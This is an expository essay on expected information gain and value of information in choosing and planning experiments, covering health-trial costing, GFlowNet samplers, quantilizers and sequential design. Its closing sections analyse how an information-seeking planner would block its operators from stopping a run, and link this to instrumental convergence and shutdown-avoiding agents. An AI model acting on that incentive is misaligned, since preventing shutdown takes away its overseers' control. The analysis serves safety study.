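Each figure depends on inputs that people had to supply. Breeze and colleagues followed national guidelines and valued a year of life in full health at £20,000. They counted costs to the NHS and personal social services, but not what patients spend themselves. They discounted future costs and benefits at 3.5% a year, and took their prior for SWiM's effect on weight from a workshop with four experts. They chose a ten-year horizon to match other studies and to allow for something better replacing SWiM. If SWiM were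 replaced after one year, all 24 trials would cost more than they were worth by the same calculation.

A less obvious input is whose benefits to count. The model credited each trial only with benefits to the group it recruited, although it assumed that SWiM's effect on weight did not depend on which programme people had completed. The NHS would presumably also learn something about the other groups from a trial among diabetes prevention patients. Counting the benefits to those groups would favour the single-programme trials and might change which design ranks first.

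The value people assign to health can greatly change the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). *Cost-effectiveness analysis of first-line treatments*, which compares treatments for head and neck cancer in China, reports an EVPI of about $868 when a year in full health is valued at $20,000. As that valuation rises, the EVPI falls to $656, then climbs to $5,076 at $200,000 and $13,494 at $400,000. A higher valuation makes a wrong decision more costly, but it can also make one treatment the clearer choice, which lowers the value of further research.

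What a trial measures can matter more than its size. *The cost-effectiveness of penicillin allergy assessment pathway (PAAP)* estimates the EVSI of a further trial at £249 per patient if it measures only clinical outcomes, and £3,097 if it also collects costs and quality of life. Net value was highest with 840 participants, at £241.7 million. Recruiting the 1,267 needed for the original statistical target would give almost the same net value, £241.5 million.

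According to *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information*, value-of-information calculations have usually supplemented the standard sample-size calculation without replacing it. The standard calculation also requires a judgement about what matters, because someone has to decide how large an effect would be clinically meaningful.

### Prices and limits

Experimenters who score by EIG also need to set a price per bit when experiments differ in cost. Suppose experiment 1 has an EIG of 1 bit and costs £300, while experiment 2 has an EIG of 0.531 bits and costs £100. Experiment 1 has the higher net score if a bit is worth more than £426, and experiment 2 does if a bit is worth less. Dividing bits by pounds avoids setting a price, but it ranks experiment 2 higher even for someone who would pay £1,000 for a bit. It would also rank a one-penny experiment that yields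 a thousandth of a bit above both.

People can assign a penalty to a possible harm or limit its risk. Suppose drilling a borehole would settle whether the well is contaminated, but has a 1% chance of letting sewage in. If a correct call about the well is worth 1, the borehole has an EVSI of 0.50, compared with 0.40 for the 90% accurate test, which carries no risk. A penalty of 5 for sewage lowers the borehole's score to 0.45, which is still higher than the test's. A penalty of 20 lowers it to 0.30, which is below the test's.

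If the result would also settle the question for 99 other villages that share the same groundwater, the two experiments are worth 50 and 40 before the penalty, while still only one well is at risk. The borehole then scores 49.8 and is again the better choice. A limit that excludes any experiment with more than a 0.5% chance of polluting a well would rule out the borehole in every version of the example.

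Whether the limit gives the better answer depends on the harm. A benefit to a hundred villages should outweigh the harm if sewage only means a repair bill. But many would say that benefits to others can't justify harming people who never agreed to the risk, and setting a limit is a way to act on that view. For a short, fixed list of experiments, a large penalty often leads to the same choice as a limit. The difference matters more for a system that invents its own experiments, because it may find one informative enough to outweigh any penalty.

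Limits have weaknesses too. Someone has to estimate the probability of harm, and a 0.5% limit allows a risk of 0.49% but rules out the nearly identical risk of 0.51%. Limiting the risk of each experiment also doesn't limit the total risk. A hundred experiments, each with an independent 0.5% risk of polluting a well, have a 39% chance of polluting at least one.

### An AI that ranks experiments for someone else

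An AI that ranks experiments by EVSI for a person needs the acts the person could take, the payoff of each act in each state, the people whose payoffs count, the period over which they count, and the costs and limits. If the person leaves something out, the system has to fill it in or calculate without it. A simple program might treat both kinds of error as equally bad and give no weight to any harm nobody mentioned.

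Leaving out an act can make research look more valuable than it is. In the earlier example, the villagers could only close the well or leave it open, with a loss of 1 for closing a clean well and 100 for drinking contaminated water. Closing it has an expected loss of 0.5, so no test can be worth more than 0.5. If they could also chlorinate the water for a loss of 0.05, no test could be worth more than 0.05.

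Leaving out a decision can also make useful research look worthless. If nobody lists a clinic's choice of antibiotic, for example, a kit that identifies strains of bacteria has a calculated value of zero.

A misstated payoff can distort the ranking of tests even when the list of acts is complete. Suppose chlorination isn't available and the system treats the two errors as equally bad. It then recommends the 90% test over the one that reveals the truth with probability 0.6, although only the second test has any value under the villagers' real payoffs.

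If the villagers make the final decision themselves, they will ignore the result of the 90% test, so they lose only the chance to run the better one. The error is more serious if the system also controls the well and keeps it closed until a test favours opening it. Without a test, the villagers' expected loss is 0.5. A free 90% test raises it to 5.05, because the system opens the well whenever the result is "clean". Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it measures the gain by the payoffs that guide the choice, which here are the system's.

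**Sensitivity analysis.** Let R be how many times worse it is to drink contaminated water than to close a clean well. The 90% test is worth 0.45 − 0.05R for R between 1 and 9, and nothing when R is above 9. The revealing test is worth 0.30 throughout, so the two tie at R = 3. To choose between the tests, the villagers only have to say whether drinking contaminated water is more than three times as bad as closing a clean well, which most people could answer at once, and don't have to defend the figure of 100.

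When people disagree about payoffs, the system can rank the experiments separately for each person. If the same experiment comes first in every ranking, they can run it without settling the disagreement. If not, they can at least see which disagreements affect the choice of experiment. The rankings cover only the payoffs and acts that somebody thought to include, so comparing them can't reveal one that everyone left out.

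The system can also treat R, and therefore the payoffs, as uncertain. Suppose it gives R = 1 and R = 100 equal probability, and the villagers will act on their own payoffs once they have the result. If closing a clean well counts as a loss of 1 in both cases, the 90% test is worth 0.20 on average and the revealing test 0.30. Asking the villagers for R before choosing the test would raise the expected value from 0.30 to 0.35, so asking is worth 0.05.

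This repair requires someone to choose a common unit for the possible payoffs, and that choice affects how much each possibility counts in the average. If drinking contaminated water counts as a loss of 1 in both cases instead, closing a clean well is a loss of 1 or 0.01. The two averages then become 0.20 and 0.15, and the ranking reverses. Comparing experiments that serve different decisions raises a related problem. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* advises against using the increase in expected utility for this comparison when attitudes to risk matter. One alternative is the buying price, the most that someone should pay for the information.

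These repairs are harder to apply when the payoffs are built into a trained network. In *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making*, Huang, Acerbi and colleagues (2024) used many simulated series of experiments to train a neural network to select experiments for a specified decision. One part of the network selects the next experiment, and another predicts the outcomes on which the decision depends. The training reward is the increase in the expected utility of the best decision after each result. The trained network can select an experiment quickly, without a new optimization each time.

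Huang and colleagues tested their network on synthetic data, where it had to choose one of four treatments for a new patient after looking up earlier patients' records. They set the utility at 1 for choosing the best treatment and 0 otherwise. The network chose correctly significantly more often than five other methods, including one designed to gain information about which decision is best. In another test, the utility was the total accuracy of three chosen settings for a machine learning program. The network did best on all four benchmarks, and its lead was clearest in the first ten queries.

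These results are good evidence that training for a decision can improve it, when the utility used in training is the one that matters. But the medical utility scores choosing a slightly inferior treatment the same as choosing a fatal one. The reward also includes a discount factor that can make later improvements count for less, although the treatment depends only on what is known at the end. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that performance could suffer if the utility changes after training. To compare rankings under several payoffs, a user would need several trained networks, or one that takes the payoffs as an input.

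### Whether stating the goal makes it safer

The case for stated payoffs is that other people can check them. Anyone who thinks £20,000 is too little for a year of healthy life, or that ten years is too long, can change the figure in Breeze and colleagues' analysis and see whether the ranking changes. Readers can't do this with a weighting they don't know about, such as the one hidden in the unit for fluoride.

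The argument against relying on stated payoffs is that most people can't state them well, and a precise wrong number can do more damage than a vague criterion. EIG ranks the revealing test above the 90% test, which is correct for anyone whose R is above 3. Villagers whose true R was above 3 but who carelessly accepted R = 1 would have done better with EIG. An EVSI calculation also leaves out the value that information might have for decisions nobody has listed, so EIG about a broad target suits basic research better.

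The objection is weaker for a decision that people already face. EIG also requires a judgement of what matters, because someone has to choose its target. A rough answer can be enough to settle the ranking, as the tie at R = 3 shows. Stating a payoff and testing how much it matters is usually better than leaving it implicit, provided that someone with the authority to change the payoff looks at the result.

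That proviso matters most when the system runs experiments itself. A payoff defined by the state of the water gives the system a practical goal. If the system maximizes total expected payoff, it has reason to choose experiments for their side effects as well as for the information they provide. For example, it might prefer a test that adds chlorine to the well because chlorine makes the water safer. The villagers might welcome that, but the system would ignore the harm to fish downstream if the payoffs leave it out.

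## Sampling experiments in proportion to information gain

After scoring every experiment, a system usually runs the one with the highest score. The alternative is to draw an experiment at random, with probability proportional to its score. In the earlier example of questions A and B, when both questions are in the target, opening the box has an EIG of 1 bit and testing the well has an EIG of 0.531 bits. A maximizer always opens the box, while a proportional sampler opens it 1/1.531 = 65% of the time and tests the well the other 35%.

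The sampler gains 0.84 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for the maximizer and 0.77 for someone who chooses between the two experiments by tossing a coin. People accept this loss because they expect more varied batches of experiments and less damage from errors in the estimated gains. Some also hope that a sampler will favor extreme options less strongly than a maximizer does.

A maximizer uses only the order of the scores, whereas a sampler also uses their sizes. Suppose the 30 measurements can be divided between nitrate and fluoride either 15/15 or 29/1. With the vague prior used earlier, the EIGs of these splits are 9.55 and 8.10 bits, so a sampler that uses EIG picks the even split 54% of the time. Someone could instead score each split by the reciprocal of the determinant of the posterior covariance. This score ranks the splits in the same order as EIG, but a sampler that uses it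 picks the even split 88% of the time. Two scores that are equivalent for a maximizer can therefore lead to quite different samplers, and somebody has to choose between them.

### How a GFlowNet learns to sample

The shares are easy to work out by hand for two experiments, but chemists face something like 10⁶⁰ possible small molecules, too many to list. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) develops the theory of generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which learn to produce objects with probability roughly proportional to a given reward. The reward can be any non-negative quantity, including EIG.

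A GFlowNet builds each design in steps. Suppose the village adds a third design, which tests the well twice and has an EIG of 0.742 bits. The network first chooses between the box and the well. If it chooses the well, it then either stops at one test or adds another.

The flow is like water running from the start through these choices, with an amount equal to each finished design's reward draining out at that design. The balance condition requires the flow into every unfinished design to equal the flow out. The branch for the well must therefore carry 0.531 + 0.742 = 1.273 units, and the total at the start must be 2.273. The network should choose the well 56% of the time and, after choosing the well, add a second test 58% of the time. This gives the three designs probabilities of 44%, 23% and 33%, in proportion to their EIGs.

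When there are too many designs to add up, the network has to learn the flows from examples. Jain, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Biological Sequence Design with GFlowNets*, train theirs with a condition called trajectory balance. For designs that can be built in only one way, it is

Z × (product of the probabilities of the steps) = R(x)

where R(x) is the reward of the finished design x and Z is the network's estimate of the total flow. Training repeats four steps:

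1. Build a design with the current network, making some of the choices uniformly at random so that training doesn't get stuck on a few good designs.
2. Calculate the reward of that one design.
3. Take the logarithm of the ratio of the two sides of the condition, and square it.
4. Adjust the network and Z to make this number smaller.

If the network starts with Z = 2 and even odds at every choice, the left side for testing the well twice is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The right side is 0.742, so the adjustment raises the left side. Once the condition holds for every design, the network samples each design x with probability R(x)/Z. If several orders of steps lead to the same design, the general balance condition adds their flows together, so having more routes to a design doesn't make it more likely to be chosen.

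Users can sharpen the distribution by raising the reward to a power. In the original choice between the box and the well, squaring the EIGs increases the box's share from 65% to 78%, and raising them to the eighth power increases it to 99.4%. A power of zero makes every design equally likely, while a very large power makes the sampler almost always choose the design with the highest EIG.

### Diverse batches and errors in the reward

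Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, argue for testing diverse candidates because the reward used to score them is usually incomplete. A drug designer may score molecules by how strongly they are predicted to bind to a target protein, but the best binder may also bind to many other proteins and be toxic. Similar molecules are likely to fail together, so a varied batch has a better chance of containing one that works. They also propose using GFlowNets to estimate information gain, which could then be used to choose experiments.

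The 2022 experiments used a different reward, which combined a model's prediction of how useful each sequence would be with the model's uncertainty. The sampler therefore served a practical goal as well as an epistemic one. The main task was to design antimicrobial peptides, short proteins that kill microbes, over ten rounds of 1,000 candidates each. The comparison below covers the 100 best sequences from each method. Diversity is the average distance between these sequences, and novelty is the average distance from each one to the nearest sequence in the starting data.

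| Method | Score | Diversity | Novelty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GFlowNet with uncertainty and past data | 0.932 | 22.3 | 28.4 |
| The same without uncertainty | 0.909 | 16.4 | 17.2 |
| GFlowNet with neither | 0.868 | 11.3 | 15.7 |
| DynaPPO, which uses reinforcement learning | 0.938 | 12.1 | 9.3 |

The full GFlowNet matched the score of DynaPPO, a method that searches for high rewards, and its sequences were nearly twice as diverse. But the plain GFlowNet scored lower than DynaPPO, and its sequences were slightly less diverse. So sampling in proportion to reward can't by itself explain the diversity of the full system, which also needed the uncertainty estimates and the old data. On a second task, designing short DNA sequences that bind to human proteins, the full system had the best score of nine methods, 0.84, but its diversity, 4.53, was lower than that of seven of the other eight.

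A batch can also be varied without randomness. Suppose the village can run two experiments at once and may repeat one. Opening the box twice gains 1 bit, because the second look adds nothing. Drawing two experiments independently, with a 65% chance of the box and a 35% chance of the well each time, gains 1.21 bits on average. Scoring each pair as a whole and choosing the best leads to one look in the box and one test of the well, which gains 1.531 bits. Sampling improves only on a maximizer that ignores overlap between experiments. It remains useful when the score leaves out something important, such as toxicity, because no calculation with that score can correct for the omission.

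The evidence that sampling protects against errors in the reward is mixed. In a third task, Jain and colleagues searched for fluorescent proteins with a reward model trained on mutations of a single protein. The GFlowNet and DynaPPO both scored 0.05, while a method that stays close to known sequences scored 0.831. These are corrected figures, since they found problems with this task after publication. They blame the low scores on false peaks in the learned reward. *Improved Off-policy Reinforcement Learning in Biological Sequence Design* (2024) likewise notes that earlier methods of exploration with GFlowNets assume an accurate reward, and it limits how far the search may stray from known sequences.

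Sampling experiments in proportion to their estimated information gain protects against rare errors in the estimates. Suppose a list of 1,000 experiments has one with an estimated gain of 5 bits and 999 with 1 bit each. If the 5-bit estimate is wrong and that experiment yields no information, a maximizer gains nothing, while a sampler still gains 0.995 bits on average. But if 500 of the experiments have a mistaken estimate of 5 bits, the sampler picks one of those 83% of the time, which is worse than the 50% from a uniform draw. There could be a great many such errors among proteins far from the training data, because there are so many possible proteins there.

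### The preference that remains

A sampler doesn't always choose the best experiment, but one can still describe it as maximizing something. Among all ways of assigning probabilities p(x) to the designs, sampling in proportion to R(x) gives the highest value of

Σ p(x) log R(x) + H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of the choice itself. To see why, write the sum as Σ p(x) log (R(x)/p(x)). This equals log Z minus the relative entropy from R(x)/Z to p(x), so it is highest when the two distributions match. For the box and the well, shares of 65% and 35% give 0.614 bits, a coin toss between them gives 0.543, and always opening the box gives zero.

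The sampler therefore encodes a preference for both higher log reward and variety. Raising the reward to a power β multiplies the log-reward term by β. Because the reward enters as a logarithm, an improvement from 0.01 to 0.1 bits counts as much as one from 0.1 to 1.

*Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Batch Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (Sharrock, 2026) avoids that logarithm by weighting each batch of experiments by exp(EIG/λ) times its probability under a reference distribution. Sampling batches in proportion to these weights is the unique best choice for someone who wants a high average EIG but faces a penalty, scaled by λ, for departing from the reference distribution. Sharrock says the temperature λ can be read as an explicit preference for exploration or as a computational device. On the second reading, a program can search for the maximum by drawing many batches at random and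 keeping the one with the highest estimated EIG.

The same connection appears in machine learning, where Jain and colleagues point out that an earlier GFlowNet training rule is equivalent to soft Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, when each sequence can be built in only one way. This is relevant to the Scientist AI because *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes to design experiments from probabilistic predictions without reinforcement learning agents.

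The identity alone does not show that a sampler has a preference. Any set of positive probabilities maximizes this expression for some reward, because one can set the reward equal to the probabilities, so even a die would count as having a preference. But an engineer who trains a GFlowNet on EIG chooses the reward beforehand, and training changes the network until its choices follow that reward. Changing the target from both questions to A alone would reduce the box's share from 65% to zero. The sampler therefore does prefer information about the target, although it acts on that preference less consistently than a maximizer.

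### Extreme options and near-copies

In the list of 1,000 experiments, the sampler picks the 5-bit experiment 5/1,004 = 0.5% of the time. If the rewards are raised to the eighth power, it picks that experiment 99.7% of the time. Sharpening the distribution to get better experiments can therefore bring back nearly all the pressure toward the extreme option. Keeping the best of many draws has the same effect, because 1,000 draws at the original power have a 99.3% chance of including the 5-bit experiment at least once.

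Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes a more controlled way to limit this pressure. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the experiments people in the field normally run. It ranks the experiments by score and draws one from the top fraction q, with probability proportional to its base probability. With a uniform base distribution and q = 1%, it draws from the top ten of the 1,000 experiments, so it picks the 5-bit one 10% of the time.

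A quantilizer makes no design more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. So if an experiment drawn from the base distribution has a 1 in 10,000 chance of polluting a well, one chosen by a quantilizer with q = 1% has at most a 1% chance, however wrong the score is about that danger. The guarantee is weaker if the base distribution is more likely to produce harmful experiments, or if q is smaller.

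Proportional sampling has a similar limit, but nobody sets it in advance. It multiplies each design's probability under a uniform draw by the ratio of that design's reward to the average reward. For the 5-bit experiment, this factor is about 5, and raising rewards to the eighth power makes it about 997. Even without an exponent, the factor can be very large when most designs yield almost no information. If one design in a million is worth 1 bit and each of the others is worth a millionth of a bit, the sampler picks the 1-bit design about half the time. Most ways of arranging laboratory equipment are probably close to worthless, so this case may be closer to practice than the list of 1,000.

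A sampler's choices also depend on how people write the list of experiments. Suppose the laboratory lists the well test ten times, once for each of ten nearly identical times of day. The box's share falls from 65% to 16%, although nobody has learned anything or changed their mind about what matters. A maximizer still opens the box. Sharrock's reference distribution can correct this by giving the ten versions the combined weight of one, but someone then has to decide which designs count as the same, much as someone had to decide whether four strains of bacteria were one hypothesis or four.

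### Simulations in which random choice did best

Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman found in *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science* that simulated scientists developed the best theories when they chose experiments completely at random, even though random choice should sacrifice the most information if sampling sacrifices information for variety. The study appeared in *Collective Intelligence* in February 2026, and the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026) reports the same main finding from the journal version. The preprint describes the simulations in detail.

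Each simulated world had 20 or 100 measurable properties, with its observations grouped into 2, 10 or 30 clusters. Five or ten agents explored it. To run an experiment, an agent set the value of one property and recorded all or half of the properties of the resulting observation. Each agent's theory was a small neural network for compressing each observation into three or six numbers and reconstructing it from them. The agents shared data or theories in one of seven ways.

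Each agent chose experiments using one of seven strategies. Confirmation agents sampled near an observation that their theory explained well, and falsification agents sampled near one that it explained badly. Disagreement agents sampled where two theories made different predictions, and two hybrid strategies combined disagreement with confirmation or falsification. Novelty agents sampled far from all earlier observations. Random agents picked a property and a value uniformly at random. All the other agents began with ten random observations and then chose at random 10% of the time.

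Dubova and colleagues ran 9,060 simulations, each lasting until the group had 300 observations. They measured how badly the theories reconstructed the agents' own data and, separately, 10,000 observations drawn from the world. The table compares four of the strategies with random choice, after adjusting for the other conditions. Positive numbers mean more error than random choice, and the units have no practical meaning.

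| Strategy | Error on the agents' own data | Error on the world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | +158 | +262 |
| Falsification | −276 | +657 |
| Disagreement | −405 | +667 |
| Confirmation | −433 | +1,228 |

Agents who used their theories to choose experiments ended up with theories that fitted their own data better but described the world less accurately. Their observations were narrower and easier to explain, so they had little sign that anything was wrong. Agents who sought novelty collected varied but untypical observations. In a further 8,906 simulations, agents trained their theories on 10, 50 or 100 random observations before using their strategies, and the ranking of the strategies stayed much the same.

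These results give reason for caution when judging a theory by data that the theory helped to choose. They are weaker evidence about EIG, because none of the seven strategies calculated it. A strategy that samples near badly explained observations could keep returning to a noisy region, whereas EIG would avoid that region if the model represented the noise correctly. Dubova and colleagues accept that specific active-learning algorithms can beat random choice when the algorithms' assumptions hold, but say that those algorithms rarely resemble what scientists do.

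The measure of success also favors random choice, because it tests theories on typical observations from the whole world and so rewards agents who sample widely. Dubova and colleagues acknowledge that a group got no credit for having each member specialize in one region. A doctor who needs to understand one rare cluster might rank the strategies differently, so the result also depends on a target.

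Musslick, Hewson and colleagues, including Dubova, used a different setting in *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research* (2023). Their program tried to recover four established models of human cognition by fitting a logistic regression to simulated data. They ran 400 simulations, 20 for each of five sampling strategies on each model. Each simulation had 50 rounds of ten experimental conditions.

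They compared four strategies with random choice on each of the four models. In these 16 comparisons, random choice won eight, lost one and tied seven. It lost to falsification, which reduced the error by about 2% in a task about choosing between gambles. In a task about switching between activities, choosing conditions where two models disagreed raised the error by 37%.

Musslick and colleagues attribute the poor results to narrow sampling. That can't be the whole explanation, because testing where the model's predictions were least certain produced the least varied outcomes on all four models, but tied with random choice on three of them. A logistic regression also can't represent the cognitive models exactly. Random choice may do well here partly because it keeps testing conditions that seem uninformative under a wrong model, like the middle of the range when someone assumes a straight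 line.

### Whether uniform random choice is free of goals

A uniform draw from a fixed list of experiments uses no score and favours nothing on the list, so it is a natural candidate for a goal-free way to choose. But someone has to write the list, and their choice of entries affects which experiments are likely to be run. If the list has ten versions of the well test and one entry for opening the box, the chance of opening the box is only one in 11.

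Continuous settings raise the same problem. Suppose a laboratory draws a drug dose at random between 1 and 100 milligrams. If every milligram is equally likely, 9% of the doses are below 10. If every tenfold range is equally likely, half of them are. Both draws are uniform, but only the second is much use for studying low doses. Musslick and colleagues' random strategy also drew each setting from a range fixed in advance. Dubova and colleagues doubt that perfectly random experimentation is possible, since even automatic software works with variables that theories or other considerations have already narrowed down, but they say scientists can still choose how much to rely on theory.

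This reply is fair as advice about learning, but someone who follows it for that reason is choosing experiments at random in order to get accurate theories, and that is an epistemic goal. A person could also choose at random out of laziness, or to be fair to several clients. The rule of drawing uniformly contains no goal, and we can't tell from someone's use of it whether they have one.

A uniform draw does not avoid harm either. If five of 100 listed experiments would pollute the well, it picks one of them 5% of the time. Someone who wants to protect the water has to remove those five from the list before the draw, which brings a practical goal into the procedure.

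## Planning a series of experiments

The maximizers and samplers described so far choose one experiment or one batch. Laboratories usually run a series and use each result to choose what to do next. For this they need a policy, a rule that chooses the next design from the history of designs and outcomes. How far ahead the policy looks can change which actions are worth taking, even when the target and the measure of information stay the same.

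### The total information from a policy

Let h be the full history after T experiments under a policy π. The total expected information gain is

Total EIG(π) = H(θ) − average over h of H(θ | h)

Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021) prove in *Deep Adaptive Design* that this equals the sum of the individual experiments' EIGs, each calculated from the beliefs held before that experiment and averaged over the histories that the policy produces. The intermediate entropies cancel, as they did for two runs of the well test.

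Greedy design maximizes each term of the sum in turn, which need not maximize the whole sum, because an early choice affects what later experiments can add. Foster and colleagues illustrate this with the task of cutting a line into three segments as evenly as possible. A greedy chooser cuts at the halfway point and then at a quarter or three-quarters, while a planner cuts at one-third and two-thirds.

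Suppose the line is a pipe with a leak that is equally likely to be anywhere along it, and each cut is a sensor that shows whether the leak is upstream or downstream. If the villagers must install both sensors before reading either, the greedy positions give 1.5 bits and the planned ones 1.585. If they can read the first sensor before placing the second, the greedy rule halves the remaining stretch each time and gives 2 bits, the most that two yes/no readings can provide. In this example, adapting to results adds about six times as much information as planning ahead.

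### Belief states, actions and rewards

Finding the best policy is a sequential decision problem. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems to choose actions that bring high total reward, write such problems as Markov decision processes. For a series of experiments, the parts are:

- The state is the current posterior, together with anything else that affects future experiments, such as the condition of the equipment.
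- The action is the next design.
- The transition is the arrival of an outcome, with probabilities given by the model, followed by an update using Bayes' rule.
- The reward is the fall in entropy.

*Optimizing Sequential Experimental Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Blau, Bonilla and colleagues, 2022) starts from this form. It proves that the form leads to the same policy as maximizing information over the series, assuming no discounting, so that a bit gained in the last experiment counts as much as one gained in the first.

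For small problems, one can find the best policy by working backwards from the last experiment. But with ten designs, two possible outcomes each and 30 experiments, there are about 10³⁹ histories. Foster and colleagues therefore train a neural network to act as the policy. Their method, deep adaptive design, repeats four steps:

1. Draw a value of the target from the prior and treat it as the truth.
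2. Let the network choose a design, simulate an outcome, add both to the history, and continue until the series is complete.
3. Draw L more values from the prior. Calculate how probable the history is under the true value, divide by its average probability under all L + 1 values, and take the logarithm.
4. Adjust the network to raise this number on average.

The average in step 4 is never higher than the total EIG and approaches it as L grows. After training, the network takes the real history as input and returns the next design almost immediately, without calculating a posterior.

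This method needs continuous designs, such as positions or times, and a model whose probabilities change smoothly with them. Blau and colleagues avoid both requirements by using reinforcement learning. The reward for each simulated experiment is the change it makes to the logarithm in step 3, so the rewards add up to the same total. The learning algorithm also varies its choices at random, which helps it find good designs far from its starting point. When Blau and colleagues instead gave the whole reward at the end of the series, the best possible policy was the same, but the trained policy gained less information.

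### How much planning gained

The table compares planned policies with methods that optimize only the next experiment. Figures are in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits), and ranges show lower and upper bounds.

| Task | Results from | Greedy | Deep adaptive design | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find two signal sources, 30 measurements | Foster and colleagues | 8.8–9.1 | 10.9–12.4 | |
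| The same | Blau and colleagues | 7.8 | 11.0–12.4 | 11.7–12.4 |
| Learn how someone values delayed money, 20 questions | Foster and colleagues | 4.5 | 5.0–5.1 | |
| Learn how someone values baskets of goods, 10 questions | Blau and colleagues | 9.5–24.4 | 10.8–13.4 | 14.0–17.8 |
| Estimate an infection rate, 4 observations | Foster and colleagues | 2.08 | 2.11 | |
| Estimate how predators hunt, 10 experiments | Blau and colleagues | 4.5 | | 4.5 |

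The advantage is large in the search for signal sources and absent or negligible in the last two tasks. For the baskets of goods, the bounds on the greedy method are too wide to show which method does better.

Not all of the advantage comes from planning. Foster and colleagues point out that greedy methods have to approximate the posterior after each result, and a poor approximation leads to poor designs. The results of Blau and colleagues support this explanation. In the search for sources, their policy was ahead of the greedy method after every experiment, including the first. No policy can beat an exact greedy choice on the first experiment, so the greedy method must have failed to find the best one. Deep adaptive design, by contrast, trailed the greedy method for the first few experiments and then overtook it, as expected of a policy that yields less information early in exchange for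 more later.

A smaller test separates the two explanations. Foster and colleagues put one source on a line, most likely near zero, and allowed two measurements. Here they could calculate the greedy choice exactly. The greedy method measures first at zero, where the signal indicates how far away the source is but not on which side. The trained network measured first at about −0.4 and then searched to the right. Its first measurement was less informative than the greedy one, but its two measurements together were more informative, and approximation errors in the greedy method can't explain that.

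Recent comparisons suggest that the value of planning is more task-dependent than it had seemed. In *TestBED*, Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues (2026) trained several methods for 12 hours each on identical hardware and tested them on eight tasks. No method was best on every task. A well-tuned static design, which fixes the whole series in advance, did surprisingly well on several popular tasks. Such a design plans but doesn't adapt, so these tasks may be poor tests of the value of a policy that does both.

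Kerrigan and colleagues also found that giving the network the current step as an input could matter more than the choice of method. In the search for sources, this raised the lower bound for deep adaptive design from 5.7 to 14.3 nats with one network architecture and from 12.1 to 15.4 with another. They explain that the value of an experiment depends on how many remain. But the reinforcement-learning method stayed near 12 nats with or without it.

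A system can plan less far ahead than its description suggests. The stated objective of ALINE, a method from 2025, covers information over the whole series of experiments, but Kerrigan and colleagues note that its training rewards each choice only for its immediate gain, which makes the policy greedy. ALINE did worse than random choice on several tasks, although they suspect that its restriction to a finite pool of designs also hurt it.

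### A repair that yields no information

Suppose a laboratory has two rounds left and a faulty instrument. Measuring with the faulty instrument yields 0.3 bits each time. Repairing it takes a round and yields nothing, but a measurement with the repaired instrument yields 1 bit. Working backwards gives the best plan:

1. In the last round, measuring is best. It yields 0.3 bits if the instrument is still faulty and 1 bit if it works.
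2. In the first round, measuring leads to a total of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 bits, while repairing leads to 0 + 1 = 1 bit.

The planner repairs the instrument and gains 1 bit, while the greedy chooser measures twice and gains 0.6 bits. The greedy chooser would never make the repair, even with a thousand rounds left.

The repair is an instrumental step, meaning it is valued only for what it makes possible. The score doesn't need a separate term that rewards working instruments. A longer horizon also justifies repairs that are less likely to succeed. With two rounds left, the repair is worth trying if its chance of success is above 43%, while a 5% chance is enough with ten rounds left and a new question to measure in each.

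Whether the greedy rule chooses to repair the instrument depends on how people divide the work into experiments. If they list "repair the instrument, then measure" as a single experiment, the rule picks it, because 1 bit is more than 0.3. A greedy system can therefore carry out long chains of instrumental steps if a person or another program combines them into one design.

The original deep adaptive design method could not represent this repair because it assumes that each experiment's outcome depends only on the target and that experiment's design. Its gains came entirely from arranging measurements well. Kerrigan and colleagues' software accepts models in which outcomes depend on earlier actions, so a user could include a repair.

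### Wider choices of action

Most laboratories would welcome a system that repairs its instruments. But the same calculation applies to any action that affects later experiments, including buying equipment, getting into a restricted database, and preventing someone from ending the series.

Suppose a system has 20 rounds left, each worth 0.5 bits on a new question, and there is a 10% chance that its operators will stop the series after this round. The system could spend this round making sure that they can't. It would give up 0.5 bits now and save an expected 0.95 bits, which is 10% of the 9.5 bits available from the other 19 rounds. A planner whose score counts only information would therefore block the operators if that were one of its available actions. Its incentive to keep running comes from the number of rounds left, the available actions and the information still to be gained, even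 though the score doesn't reward running itself.

This is a special case of what writers on AI risk call instrumental convergence. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad quotes Nick Bostrom's version, that some things help to achieve a wide range of final goals, and challenges its use to argue that AI systems will seek power. The argument about information seekers is easier to make than the general one because people have written down the goal and can calculate what serves it. It still holds only if the system can take the action and predict its effects, and if nothing else in the score outweighs the gain.

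### Knowledge-seeking agents

The clearest formal work concerns idealized agents whose only objective is information. Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, describes such an agent as halfway between Solomonoff's method of prediction and AIXI, a theoretical agent that combines a universal prior with the pursuit of reward. The knowledge-seeking agent's goal is to explore its world completely, and it needs no teacher to supply rewards. According to *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), these agents differ from a Bayesian reward-maximizer only in their utility functions. An agent that seeks information instead of reward therefore uses the same method of long-term planning.

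*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) extends the idea to worlds that contain chance. Its agent maximizes expected information gain about which world it is in, and does not count noise as information. *AIXIjs* (2017) compares an information-gain agent with two agents that seek unpredictable observations, in a simulated grid with a tile that produces random observations. The two agents stopped exploring and watched the tile. The information-gain agent ignored it because the tile's observations, like a coin toss, had an EIG of zero.

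Orseau and colleagues also show that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. This result is the closest to the argument about continued operation, because a permanent shutdown would deprive such an agent of all the information it could still have gathered, as would a trap from which it could learn nothing more. The agent also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, so it doesn't have to try every dangerous action to learn what would happen. These results are about ideal agents, so they identify an incentive but don't show how any existing system behaves.

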